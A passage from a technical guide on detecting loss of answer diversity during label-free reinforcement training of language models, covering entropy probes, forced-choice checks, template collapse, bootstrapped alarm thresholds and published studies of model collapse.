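Fewer incorrect outputs therefore explain almost all of the fall on HumanEval but only about a sixth of it on IFEval. The MBPP figure is doubtful because the average scores in the same paper imply that 62% to 65% of the loss remained. A separate measure of code structure also shows clear narrowing on MBPP, where the average distance between correct programs fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.59 for Think.

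The HumanEval figure has a different weakness. A problem counts towards the diversity of correct responses only if the model solves it at least twice in 16 attempts, and only 18% of the base model's programs were correct. The base model's diversity score therefore comes mostly from problems that were easy for it, while the later models' scores cover many harder ones.

These percentages describe distances between embeddings, not entropy. On the mathematics problems, all correct responses have the same final answer, so their answer entropy is zero before and after training. Their method or wording narrowed instead. A developer therefore can't use the table to correct a fall in answer entropy on a probe.

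Weak responses can disappear in creative writing, even though there are no wrong answers to remove. On story prompts, Think's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A language model judge chose Think's stories over the base model's in 97% of comparisons. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety of meaning but won only about half of its comparisons. Some of Think's loss in variety of meaning probably came from writing better stories, but the study can't show how much.

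The loss of errors can't explain the drop in diversity on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Think lost 79% of the base model's diversity there, and its accuracy fell from 10.0% to 8.6%. The share of questions it answered correctly at least once in 16 attempts fell from 28.5% to 19.3%.

Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, tracked answer entropy directly. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K problems with GRPO and true labels, and fine-tuned other copies on the model's own shortest correct solutions. Over three seeds, GRPO lowered answer entropy by 0.16 on average, while fine-tuning raised it by 0.08 to 0.09. GRPO also raised accuracy by about five percentage points, and fine-tuning slightly reduced it.

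To separate narrowing from improved accuracy, the comparison used only wrong answers, exactly four per problem. The GRPO model's wrong answers were only 2% to 3% less varied than those of the fine-tuned models, so most of the original gap came from accuracy. But some narrowing was real, because the GRPO model's correct solutions were about 15% less varied in wording, and trimming them all to the same length hardly changed this.

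A developer can use the same method after the probes trigger an alarm. The list of valid answers from the initial screening is enough to sort the saved responses of the reference model and the current checkpoint. The developer then compares the spread of valid answers between the two, using the same number of valid responses from each. Unequal numbers could hide slight narrowing, because smaller samples underestimate entropy more.

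### Asking, listing and declining

Entropy can fall because a model has learned to handle an ambiguous question better. Suppose a model that knows both *Jungle Book* films answers "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" with Sterling Holloway half the time and Scarlett Johansson the other half. Its entropy is 0.69 nats. If it learns to respond 90% of the time by asking which film the user means, and splits its remaining answers evenly between the two actors, entropy falls to 0.39 nats, counting the clarifying question as an answer. If it instead learns to always list both actors with their films, entropy falls to zero.

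Lake and colleagues found that Llama 2's chat version mostly presents both sides of a controversy. They also checked whether it leaves out useful content from the base model's responses. On a separate set of open-ended questions, they used GPT-4 to rate how helpful each base response was and how much of it a chat response covered. The poorly covered responses tended to be unhelpful, so the chat version left out little of value. Putting three example exchanges in the prompt also made the base model more consistent, without any further training.

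Developers can train models to list alternatives deliberately. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write out each reading of a request with its own answer. One example is a request to a database for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget could apply to both genres or only to thrillers.

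For ambiguous requests, the reward is the share of valid answers that the response covers. For clear requests, it is the share of the response's answers that are correct, which discourages unnecessary alternatives. On Ambrosia, a set of database requests, the trained model gave every valid answer for 74.1% of the ambiguous requests. Without this training, the same model did so for 3.8% when prompted to list the possible readings.

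Other methods train models to ask clarifying questions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) combines a reward for useful questions with a bonus for asking when a request is ambiguous. The reward alone produced useful questions but too few, while the bonus alone produced more questions but less useful ones. *SpeakRL* (2025) also rewards well-timed questions and trains the model to put special markers around them, which would make them easy for a monitor to count.

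These methods need information that majority voting doesn't provide, such as lists of valid answers or people's judgements of what is ambiguous. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* leaves estimating ambiguity without labels to future work, and *Let Me Clarify* (2026) reports that clarifying questions are still rare in practice. So if a model trained only on votes over mathematics problems suddenly starts asking for clarification, the developer should look for other training data that taught it to do so.

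Voting could also teach a model to decline to answer for no good reason. If the software that extracts answers accepts "unknown", a majority for "unknown" earns the same reward as any other majority, and the model can lock in on it. Saparina and Lapata saw a milder version of this in training with true labels. "Unknown" was the right answer to some training questions, and the model learned to give it too often.

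If a model starts declining single-answer control questions that it used to answer correctly, it hasn't become better at recognising ambiguity. Listing several readings of a clear question is also a bad sign. On clear questions about short passages, only 41% of the answers from Saparina and Lapata's model were right, because it often added readings that nobody intended. The untrained model had the same problem when asked to list readings.

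*What Is a Clarification?* proposes that a model should decline if it can reach no valid answer, answer if it can reach one, and ask for clarification if it can reach several. This rule suits underspecified questions, but not prompts such as "Name one component of the fire triangle", where any valid answer gives the user what they asked for. This innocent explanation for falling entropy is therefore less likely with "Name one" prompts, which is another reason to prefer them as probes.

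### Coding the responses by type

To find out whether asking, listing or declining has lowered entropy, the developer can sort every response into one of five types:

- **One answer:** "Sterling Holloway."
- **Several answers:** "Holloway in the 1967 film, Johansson in the 2016 one."
- **A clarifying question:** "Which film do you mean?"
- **A refusal:** "I don't know."
- **Other:** off-topic or unfinished text.

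A language model can do the sorting, as GPT-4 did for Lake and colleagues. It should use the same instructions for every checkpoint, and someone should read a sample of its classifications. The developer then tracks the share of each response type, along with the entropy among only those responses that give one answer. In the example where the model asks which film 90% of the time, the entropy among the single-answer responses is still 0.69 nats, so when the model does answer, it still names the two actors equally often.

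The difficulty is sample size. If the model asks for clarification in 90% of cases, 16 responses will contain only one or two direct answers on average. Taking 160 would give about 16, but would require ten times the compute. More samples also wouldn't help if the model always asks.

### Forcing a single choice

An easier solution is to use a second prompt that requires a choice. For the *Jungle Book* question, this prompt could add "Reply with one name only. Do not ask a question or give alternatives." It shouldn't mention the candidate names, because their order might influence the answer. Each forced choice should come from a new request, so the model doesn't see its earlier reply. The developer also needs forced choices from the reference model, since the added instruction may change the entropy.

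The following cases show how to read the two measurements together. All entropies are in nats.

| Ordinary responses | Entropy | Forced choices | Entropy | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each actor 50% | 0.69 | Each actor 50% | 0.69 | Reference model |
| Always asks which film | 0 | Each actor 50% | 0.69 | Has learned to ask, without narrowing |
| Always asks which film | 0 | Holloway 95% | 0.20 | Has learned to ask, but has also narrowed |
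| Holloway 95% | 0.20 | Holloway 95% | 0.20 | Has narrowed |

The third row shows why this check is useful even when the ordinary responses look good. A model can learn to ask sensible questions while locking in on the answer it would give if forced to choose.

The case for forced choices rests on this reasoning rather than on experiments. One weakness is that a model that would normally ask for clarification may instead choose the reading that most users intend. If most people who ask about the snake mean the 1967 film, choosing Holloway is sensible. Forced choices are easier to interpret when no reading is much more common than the others.

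If the forced choices have narrowed, the developer can ask the model for a list to see whether it can still give the other answers. Puri and colleagues found that the model they had trained to give a single diagnosis could still produce most of the missing alternatives. When they asked it for three diagnoses in one response instead of sampling it three times, its diversity score rose from 0.62 to 0.99, and the share of correct diagnoses rose from 62% to 67%.

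But the answers on the list have to be valid. Before any of this training, the same model's lists scored 0.93 for diversity, but only 31% of the diagnoses were correct. A short list also has to be compared with the reference model's lists, because the model may simply be bad at listing. Saparina and Lapata found that neither repeated sampling nor different prompts brought out the readings that their trained model could give.

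A complete list doesn't rule out lock-in. A model that always answers "heat" when asked for one thing a fire needs may still name heat, fuel and oxygen when asked for all three. The list shows that the model can produce the alternatives, but its single answers have narrowed to one of them.

### New information settles the question

Some questions have several plausible answers only because information is missing. Puri and colleagues describe a patient with fever and pain in the lower right abdomen, who might have appendicitis or a kidney stone. A doctor would order blood and urine tests. A model that divides its answers between the two diagnoses should concentrate on one if the test results clearly support it. This fall in entropy is learning, because the results have changed the target distribution.

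The researchers also created this kind of uncertainty on purpose. They took questions that normally come with ten paragraphs of text, only two of which are relevant, and removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs. Each question still had one right answer, but the model could often only guess at it. Restoring the missing text should lower entropy for a good reason.

A probe's entropy can fall for a good reason if its answers depend on evidence that could change. One dataset in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* consists of yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence, such as "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?" The collapse of Roman institutions supports a yes, while achievements in the Islamic world and the Carolingian empire support a no. A model that learned more history might reasonably settle on one side. By contrast, new discoveries are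 unlikely to change the fact that fuel is part of the fire triangle.

Label-free rewards come from the model's own answers, so they add no new facts about the world. New facts have to come from the text of the training prompts, tools such as web search, or other data in the same run. If a search of these sources finds nothing related to a probe, new information probably didn't cause entropy to fall on that probe. The main exception is when the model reasons better and works out something new from facts it already knew.

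If the search does find relevant text, the developer can add it to the probe and give both to the frozen reference model to test whether the text explains the fall in entropy. Suppose the reference model normally answers "yes" and "no" equally often on the Middle Ages question, and the current checkpoint answers "no" 95% of the time. If the reference model also answers "no" about 95% of the time after reading the text, the text is enough to explain the change. If its answers are still evenly split, something else is probably responsible. The test may exaggerate the text's effect, because a passage in the prompt may influence a model more than one it saw during training.

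### A convention or format selects one answer

Training can also teach a model which answer people usually want. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* gives the example "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", for which "anagram" and "dyslexia" are both valid answers. A model trained on many quiz questions may learn that people who ask this usually want "anagram". Its entropy then falls because it has got better at guessing what the user means.

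Conventions are harder to judge on mathematics probes. If a probe asks for one possible number of years before a man has between 80 and 100 trees, a model may learn to always give the smallest valid answer. This is a real convention if the model learned it from many training problems that ask for the smallest value, but it is arbitrary and counts as lock-in if the votes just happened to favour that value. A control run on true labels can help distinguish the two, because a convention that comes from the training problems should appear there too.

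The developer can also ask for the other answer explicitly. "What learning disability can make people mix up the letters of a word?" should produce "dyslexia", and "Give any valid answer except the smallest" should produce a larger number of years. If the reference model could do this and the current one can't, training has done more than teach a convention. Success is weaker evidence that training taught only a convention, since a model that has locked in on one answer to the vague question may still answer the precise version correctly.

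Fine-tuning can create a general habit of giving one answer. Saparina and Lapata also fine-tuned their model on example answers, deliberately using three ambiguous questions for every clear one. The model still learned to give a single answer. On ambiguous questions about short passages, 70% of its answers were right, but it covered all the valid answers for only 20% of the questions. The original model, with prompting alone, did so for 46%.

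The response format is another possible cause. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* cites evidence that chat templates, the fixed text that surrounds each message, can reduce diversity. The researchers tested a different part of the format by making the Think models answer without writing out any reasoning. For the final Think model, this raised average diversity only from 0.12 to 0.14, far below the base model's 0.32. They concluded that the loss of diversity was in the model's weights.

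The exceptions were mostly in summarisation. On news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, diversity rose from 0.09 to 0.22 without the reasoning. But the share of summaries that a language model preferred to the reference summaries fell from 98% to 50%, so some of the extra variety may have been poor writing. A change of format can raise entropy by making the model's answers worse, so the developer should check that the answers are still valid before concluding that the old format was keeping entropy low.

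As with the far probes, the developer can test whether the format affects entropy by asking the same question in two formats, such as a boxed answer and a plain sentence. If entropy falls only for boxed answers, that could still be a serious problem when the training problems also require boxed answers.

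## Reading the entropy gap from round to round

Sorting responses and asking follow-up questions for every prompt at every checkpoint takes too long. A developer can instead use two summary numbers to decide when a closer look is worthwhile.

The entropy gap is the mean answer entropy on the many-answer probes minus the mean on the single-answer controls, both measured at the same checkpoint. The drop from reference compares the current checkpoint with the reference model on the same prompts. A simple formula connects the two:

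current gap = reference gap − drop on probes + drop on controls.

The gap alone doesn't show which group of prompts has moved. It shrinks by 0.3 nats whether the probes lose that much entropy or the controls gain it. A drop on the probes could mean that the model has narrowed its answers, or just that it is making fewer errors on every kind of question. The controls help distinguish these cases because they should also lose entropy if the model is making fewer errors overall.

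### How learning and lock-in change the gap

When a model is mostly right, nearly all of its entropy on a control comes from wrong answers, so learning should bring that entropy close to zero. On a probe, learning removes the wrong answers but leaves the spread over valid ones. The gap should therefore hold or widen. A model that locks in comes to favour one answer on both kinds of prompt, so both entropies approach zero and the gap shrinks.

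The figures in this example are invented. All are in nats.

| Checkpoint | Probes | Controls | Gap | Drop on probes | Drop on controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 | – | – |
| Run A | 1.20 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Run B | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.40 |

The two runs look almost the same on the controls but differ on the probes, where several answers are valid. Run A has kept most of its variety there, while Run B has lost about two thirds of it.

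Run A's figures are consistent with learning but don't prove it, because its low entropy on the controls could include confident mistakes. Output diversity alone is also a poor sign of learning. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models on eight mathematics problems with true labels. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached its maximum reward after 55 steps and had gained 10.8 points on MATH-500 by then. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps and gained 29.7 points, although the Llama models' outputs stayed more diverse throughout training.

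The gap can also widen at first in a run that is locking in. Suppose the majority-vote formula with β = 1 applies to both kinds of prompt. The earlier probe has three valid answers at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 and a wrong one at 0.1, and a control has one answer at 0.8 and four others at 0.05 each. Their entropies start at 1.28 and 0.78 nats, a gap of 0.50. One full update cuts them to 1.01 and 0.41, and the gap grows to 0.60. After three updates they are 0.32 and 0.08, and the gap has shrunk to 0.24.

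The control loses entropy faster at first because its leading answer rises from 80% to 92%, which cuts the probability on all other answers by more than half. The probe's leading answer rises from 40% to 64%, which still leaves 36% for the others. A wider gap in the first few rounds is therefore weak evidence of learning. The probe's own entropy drop gives an earlier warning of lock-in here, because after one update it is 0.27 nats, more than the 0.22 that losing errors can explain.

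### Averages that mislead

A shrinking gap can come from forgetting. Suppose the probes stay at 1.30 nats while the controls rise from 0.60 to 0.95, because the model has forgotten some of the answers and now spreads its probability over several guesses. The gap halves from 0.70 to 0.35, but the drop is zero on the probes and −0.35 on the controls. This run has a problem other than lock-in, and the developer should check which control questions the model now gets wrong.

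The mean can also stay stable when the model has narrowed to one answer on a few prompts. Suppose entropy starts at 1.30 nats on all 200 prompts, then falls to zero on 20 of them and rises to 1.44 on the other 180 because the model has learned more valid answers. The mean is still 1.30. Even if entropy on the other 180 hadn't changed, the mean would have fallen by only 0.13.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) shows that pooling scores across topics can completely hide a change in one topic. The paper monitors the quality of a language model product using scores from other models. When quality fell slightly in a single topic, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected the drop, even when an expensive judge scored 30% of the items. A monitor that tracked each topic separately detected it with the same amount of judging.

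For probes, the developer can plot the near, middle and far groups separately and count the prompts on which all 16 answers agree. If a prompt's top answer has a true probability of 0.5, the chance that all 16 samples give that answer is about 1 in 65,000, so even a few prompts with full agreement are informative. At a probability of 0.8 the chance is nearly 3%, so the count should include only prompts whose answers were well spread under the reference model.

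### Answers that become the same across prompts

Pooled answer entropy, the entropy of all the answers to all the prompts taken together, shows whether the model still gives different answers to different questions. With the same number of samples per prompt, it splits into two parts:

pooled entropy = mean entropy per prompt + dependence on the prompt.

The second part is the mutual information between prompt and answer, which measures how much an answer reveals about the prompt that produced it. It equals the pooled entropy minus the mean entropy per prompt.

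Suppose there are 100 probes with three valid answers each, and no two probes share an answer.

| What the model answers | Mean entropy per prompt | Pooled entropy | Dependence on the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each probe's three valid answers, evenly | 1.1 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| One valid answer to each probe | 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| The same three answers to every probe, evenly | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 |
| The same answer to every probe | 0 | 0 | 0 |

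The entropy gap would miss the third case, because entropy per prompt is the same as in the healthy first case. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) call this pattern template collapse. They used the same formula to study the reasoning text of models trained on puzzles, mathematics and web tasks. In their runs, the reasoning remained varied for any one input but depended less and less on the input, and this dependence fell before task success did. They trained with ordinary task rewards, so the pattern isn't specific to label-free training.

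Reasoning text varies too much to measure by counting distinct responses, so they checked how well each text matched its own prompt. For each text, they calculated the probability that the model would write it after each prompt in the batch, then recorded how often its own prompt gave the highest probability. With 64 prompts, a model whose output didn't depend on the prompt would score about 1.6%. The same check would work for probes that ask for stories.

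Answers can depend strongly on the prompt and still be wrong. The small Transformer in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* that learned an arbitrary but balanced rule would also have scored well on this measure, because its answers varied with the input.

### Patterns and what to check next

The next table combines the entropy figures with the most common answer and the type of response. Its readings follow from the arguments so far, but nobody has tested the table as a whole.

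| Probe entropy | Control entropy | Top answer | Response type | Likely reading | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly level | Falls | Same as before on most probes | One answer | Fewer errors, little narrowing | Check a few control answers for confident mistakes |
| Falls below the reference floor | Falls | The reference model's favourite, with a larger share | One answer | Lock-in | Buy labels for some training prompts |
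| Falls on a few probes | Level | A new favourite on those probes | One answer | Leaked probes or new information | Search the training data for those probes |
| Falls | Falls | The same on unrelated prompts | One answer | Collapse to a template answer | Calculate pooled entropy and read the responses |
| Level | Level | The same few answers on unrelated prompts | One answer | Template collapse | Calculate dependence on the prompt |
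| Falls | Level | Rarely gives a single answer | Clarifying questions, lists or refusals | A new way of responding | Force a single choice |
| Level | Rises | New wrong answers on controls | One answer | Forgetting | Compare control answers with the reference model's |
| Rises | Rises | No clear favourite | Off-topic or unfinished | Unstable training or changed settings | Sample the reference model again |

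### Setting an alarm

To decide whether a change in the gap is larger than chance, a developer needs an interval around it. Resampling the prompts, known as bootstrapping, provides one:

1. Draw as many probe–control pairs as the set contains, at random and with replacement, so that some pairs appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep every response to a drawn prompt, from both the reference model and the current checkpoint.
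3. Calculate how much the gap has changed since the reference.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

*Compared to What?* (2026) uses the same kind of paired draw to compare a targeted change to a prompt with a harmless one. Each draw takes a case with both of its altered versions, so differences between cases don't add noise to the comparison.

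Resampling should also keep similar prompts together. If 20 probes use one template, they may all narrow for the same reason, so they provide less information than 20 unrelated probes. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), comparisons of research proposals came in groups of six that shared background literature. Resampling whole groups instead of single comparisons widened the intervals for four models by 11% to 27%.

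Bootstrapping can be unreliable with few prompts and rare events. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports a test on 20 items in which a standard calculation gave a p-value of 0.025 and a bootstrap gave 0.18, although 99.5% of the resamples showed an effect in the same direction. A count of fully narrowed prompts in a group of 20 probes could have the same problem.

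These intervals show how much the result depends on the choice of prompts, but not how much it would vary if the developer trained the model again. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the random seed. The models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. They estimate that variation between runs was about twice the error from having only 1,000 test questions. Some measurements hardly varied, though. For example, all three models wrote their reasoning almost entirely in Greek. A developer therefore has to measure how much the entropy gap itself varies between runs.

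The true-label control runs described earlier can serve as the healthy runs. They also narrow somewhat, so an alarm based on them means that the label-free run has narrowed more than ordinary training would explain. Three runs are too few to estimate the standard deviation well. If scores follow a normal distribution, the three Greek results are compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

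Repeated checking also produces false alarms. Li applied a standard test at the 5% level every time a new measurement arrived, and it raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams where nothing had changed. Li's alternative works like a series of bets against the assumption of no change. The bettor starts with one unit, and if nothing has changed, the expected amount never grows. An alarm set at 20 units then has at most a 5% chance of ever going off, however often someone checks.

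That guarantee assumes that, without a real change, each new measurement equals the baseline on average, regardless of earlier measurements. Measurements of a slowly changing model on the same prompts violate this assumption, because a low gap at one checkpoint makes a low gap at the next more likely. A simpler method is to record the lowest gap in each healthy run and base the threshold on those minimums. Each minimum is taken over many checkpoints, so the threshold already accounts for checking the gap repeatedly. The new run must follow the same checkpoint schedule as the healthy runs and last no longer than they did.

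Suppose the minimums average 0.68 nats with a standard deviation of 0.05. For a 5% chance of a false alarm per run, again assuming a normal distribution, the threshold should be 0.17 nats below that average if it comes from three healthy runs, 0.12 below if it comes from five, and 0.10 below if it comes from ten. With five runs the threshold is 0.56, and Run B's gap of 0.25 is far below it.

The alarm should also go off only after a lasting change. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) recommends estimating how a score behaves under reference conditions and then looking for persistent departures. Zhang's (2026) results in *Silent Collapse* show both the benefit and the drawback of waiting. Zhang repeatedly trained GPT-2 on its own text and tracked the entropy of its predictions on fixed examples, treating a fall below half the starting value of 1.74 as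 an early sign of collapse.

When the training text included 10% real data, entropy fell to 1.69 and 1.71 in generations 2 and 3, then recovered to 2.21 by generation 10. Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts real text, stayed between 28 and 34 in all ten generations. An alarm at the first low value would have been false, and a rule requiring three low values in a row would have avoided it. Without real data, entropy fell below 1.74 in generation 4 and never recovered. The same rule would have delayed the alarm until generation 6, while perplexity rose from 50 to 103.

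Checking more often reduces the delay, especially early in training. In simulations where some runs collapsed and others with identical settings did not, Ding found that the outcome was decided within about the first 100 of 300 passes through the data.

The full rule is to raise an alarm if the gap stays below the threshold for three checkpoints in a row and the bootstrap interval shows a fall from the reference. To match this rule, each healthy minimum should be the lowest level that the gap stayed at or below for three checkpoints in a row. If the developer sets separate alarms for the drop on the probes, the count of narrowed prompts, and pooled entropy, each needs a stricter threshold to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%.

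### Responding to an alarm

An alarm is enough reason to pause the run, since the developer can resume from the saved checkpoint and lose little. The developer should then rule out a measurement fault. If a language model groups the answers, the developer should have it regroup the saved responses from the reference model. Those responses never change, so any change in their entropy must come from the grouping. Li used fixed examples in the same way and correctly identified a silent change of scoring model in all 60 runs.

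If the measurements are sound, the developer should check whether the majority votes have become less accurate on a random sample of training prompts. This requires buying labels only for the prompts where the reference model and the current checkpoint have different majority answers, because their accuracy can't differ on the rest. Suppose the votes on 15 prompts have gone from right to wrong and those on 5 from wrong to right. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the probability that 15 or more of the 20 would go from right to wrong is about 2%.

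When the labels confirm that the votes are getting worse, rolling back is justified. The best checkpoint to return to is one from before the gap began to fall, because the model had been narrowing for several checkpoints before the alarm. Waiting makes recovery harder. In a separate experiment on short stories, Zhang took four checkpoints from one collapsing run and retrained each briefly with a little real data. Perplexity ended at 64 and 57 for the checkpoints from generations 2 and 4, but at 92 and 124 for those from generations 6 and 8. With 20 times as much real data and four times as many training steps, all four recovered to between 37 and 41.

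Restarting with the same settings may lead to the same failure, so the developer should change something first, such as using true labels for part of the training data. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang and colleagues improved on plain majority voting by labelling 20% of the samples, using a classifier to pick those where a wrong vote would distort the update most. When they compared ways of choosing which wrong votes to correct, training still collapsed when they chose at random.

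An alarm alone doesn't show that the model is getting worse at its task. He et al. trained a model separately on each of six problems for which the reward mostly favoured wrong answers, and its answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. Abandoning a run because of an alarm, without checking any labels, could therefore throw away real progress.

An alarm also doesn't justify adding an entropy bonus until the gap recovers. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues varied the strength of the entropy bonus and the KL penalty. Both affected the entropy of the reasoning much more than how strongly the reasoning depended on the input, and they rarely led to clearly better performance. Pushing entropy too high made training unstable, and performance collapsed.

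## How well label-free warnings have worked when tested

Nobody appears to have published a test of many-answer probes during label-free training. The closest studies either track a different signal, such as the entropy of a model's predictions on ordinary text, or train the model with correct rewards. They still show how early such signals change and how often they do so in healthy runs, which helps design a direct test.

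### How early the warning comes

*Silent Collapse* reports the most favourable result for entropy as an early warning. In its main experiment, Zhang trained a small language model on TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories, and then repeatedly on stories the model had generated. The share of generated text rose by 25 percentage points per generation, reaching 100% at generation 4. After each generation, Zhang measured the average entropy of the model's predictions on 2,000 fixed prompts.

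The alarm point was half the starting entropy, as with GPT-2. Visible collapse began when perplexity on real text rose above five times its lowest value so far and never came back down. Over five runs, the median alarm came at generation 4 and the median collapse at generation 6.

Zhang reports that the alarm came first in all five runs, but the quartiles in the same paper don't fit that. The upper quartile for the alarm is generation 6, so by the usual calculation at least two runs had their alarm at generation 6 or later. The lower and upper quartiles for collapse are both generation 6, so at most one run collapsed after that. At least one run must have had no warning. The alarm rule was also somewhat flexible, because when entropy alone was ambiguous, Zhang used the earlier of the entropy alarm and a second alarm based on the model's internal representations. This can only make the warning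 look earlier.

The lead time depends heavily on how much damage counts as collapse. The table gives part of Zhang's GPT-2 results for two runs, one with no protection and one in which Zhang reduced the share of generated text as entropy fell.

| Generation | Unprotected: entropy | Unprotected: perplexity | Entropy-steered: entropy | Entropy-steered: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
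| 1 | 3.07 | 25.7 | 3.07 | 25.7 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 2.80 | 23.4 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 | 2.63 | 21.9 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 2.51 | 21.5 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 130.0 | 2.55 | 20.2 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.46 | 21.0 |

The unprotected run crossed the alarm line of 1.74 at generation 4. It collapsed at generation 7 by the five-times rule, three generations after the alarm. But perplexity had already more than doubled from its low by generation 4. The alarm gave no lead if a doubling counts as failure, and it came one generation late if any rise counts.

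A higher alarm line would not have solved the problem, because a line high enough to catch the unprotected run at generation 2 would also have set off a false alarm in the steered run. Entropy in the unprotected run had fallen from 3.48 to 2.64 by then, while perplexity was still improving, from 30.9 to 23.0. Entropy in the steered run reached 2.63 one generation later, and that run stayed healthy.

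Zhang's prompts explain part of this overlap. Zhang did not choose them for having several valid answers, and did not measure how varied a well-informed model's predictions should be. Some of the early fall in entropy may have come from learning, which would fit the improvement in perplexity.

Zhang also tested an image classifier that trained on its own labels, which is closer to label-free training. Entropy again fell before accuracy did. However, each image had one right label, and Zhang made the classifier's labels more confident before each round, so entropy would have tended to fall anyway.

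Warnings within a single response have a similar problem. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) reports a test on 24 failed responses from the language model Apertus. An alarm based on entropy over a moving window of tokens detected all 24 failures but gave early warning of only one. A classifier using the model's activations gave early warning of 11. Counting only detected failures can therefore greatly overstate how useful an alarm is.

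### Does steering by entropy help?

A warning could still be useful if acting on it improved training. In the TinyStories experiment, all five unprotected runs collapsed, but none of the five entropy-steered runs did. On average, the steered runs ended with a perplexity of 11.9 and had trained on 27% generated text.

Zhang then fixed the share at 27% from generation 1 on and ignored entropy. None of those five runs collapsed either, and their average perplexity was slightly better, at 10.9. A version that shuffled the steering schedule reached 11.6. The benefit therefore seems to have come from using less generated text, regardless of timing.

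Zhang answers that nobody would have known in advance to choose 27%, and that steering might do better when the reliability of the data changes during training. That is reasonable, but the experiment didn't include such changes.

### False alarms in healthy training

The recovery of Zhang's GPT-2 run with 10% real data showed that false alarms happen, but one run says little about how often.

*Richness Is Not Evenness* (Srivastava, 2026) tested alarm rules on more runs, most of which fine-tuned GPT-2 on its own text for nine generations. A run counted as a failure if perplexity on a held-out novel at least doubled, which happened in 95 runs. The healthy group had six models that received no training and three that were trained on human-written text. Perplexity improved by 40% in those three.

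The alarm rules measured how many different words the generated text contained and how dominant its most common word was, both on a logarithmic scale in bits. The first rule raised an alarm when either measure changed by more than one bit. It caught 92 of the 95 failing runs and flagged none of the healthy ones. Srivastava then added a second trigger for text that used fewer different words but more evenly, or the reverse. This caught the last three failures but also flagged all three healthy models trained on human text.

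The healthy group has only nine models, too few to give a reliable false-alarm rate, and six of them never trained, so they could hardly have changed. Srivastava makes the same point about a related measure, whose near-perfect score mainly shows that it detects movement.

Srivastava also tried to identify degraded text in a pool of 660 samples from 16 experimental settings. The generation number alone scored 0.91, where 0.50 is chance. Automatically selected pairs of diversity measures scored 0.90. The change in the number of different words scored 0.97, but Srivastava picked that measure after seeing the results.

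The same problem arises in label-free training. If nearly every long run collapses, an alarm that goes off after a fixed number of steps will look accurate. Always predicting collapse slightly outperformed the forecasts in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*.

For many-answer probes, the best evidence on false alarms comes from training with correct rewards. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) introduced ModeBench, a set of problems with many valid solutions that a program can check and sort. The problems cover arithmetic, algebra, Python code, planning with constraints, and colouring the points of a graph under given rules.

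They trained Qwen2.5-3B on each of the five types with three reinforcement-learning methods, using five random seeds. The reward treated every correct solution alike. On held-out problems, they measured the probability that two correct responses would give different solutions:

1 − Σ q²,

where q is the share of correct responses that give a particular solution. An even spread over two solutions scores 0.5, and a single repeated solution scores zero. Because the measure ignores wrong answers, it can't fall merely because the model makes fewer errors.

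Variety fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of method and problem type, while accuracy generally held steady or improved. On the Python problems, the starting model solved 73 of 128 held-out problems in more than one way. After training, that number was as low as 22, depending on the method.

An alarm that responded to any loss of variety would therefore have gone off in most of these healthy runs. The training and test problems were of the same type, so answers to probes further from the training data might have lost less variety. Still, the result makes a true-label baseline essential.

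But a model can learn without narrowing. d'Aliberti and colleagues also saved one example of each correct solution the model found and trained on all the saved examples equally, which improved both accuracy and variety.

### Damage that general signals miss

A monitor can also give no warning while a model gets worse. To study this, Kakati (2026, *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*) trained small image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers called features. Each synthetic image depended on three known factors, two for shape and an energy factor that mainly set the image's overall intensity. Kakati could therefore measure, at every checkpoint, how well a simple formula recovered the factors from the features.

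In nine of ten standard runs, this score rose and then fell abruptly. Across the 28 declining runs in a wider analysis, it typically peaked at 0.97 and ended at 0.77, where 1 is perfect. The training loss kept falling throughout.

Kakati tracked 11 label-free signals. At every checkpoint after the decline began, eight of them looked better in the declining runs than in runs without a decline. One was RankMe, which estimates how many directions the features use by taking the exponential of an entropy, much as the Vendi score estimates an effective number of texts. RankMe rose because the features became more evenly spread, even though they contained less information about the image.

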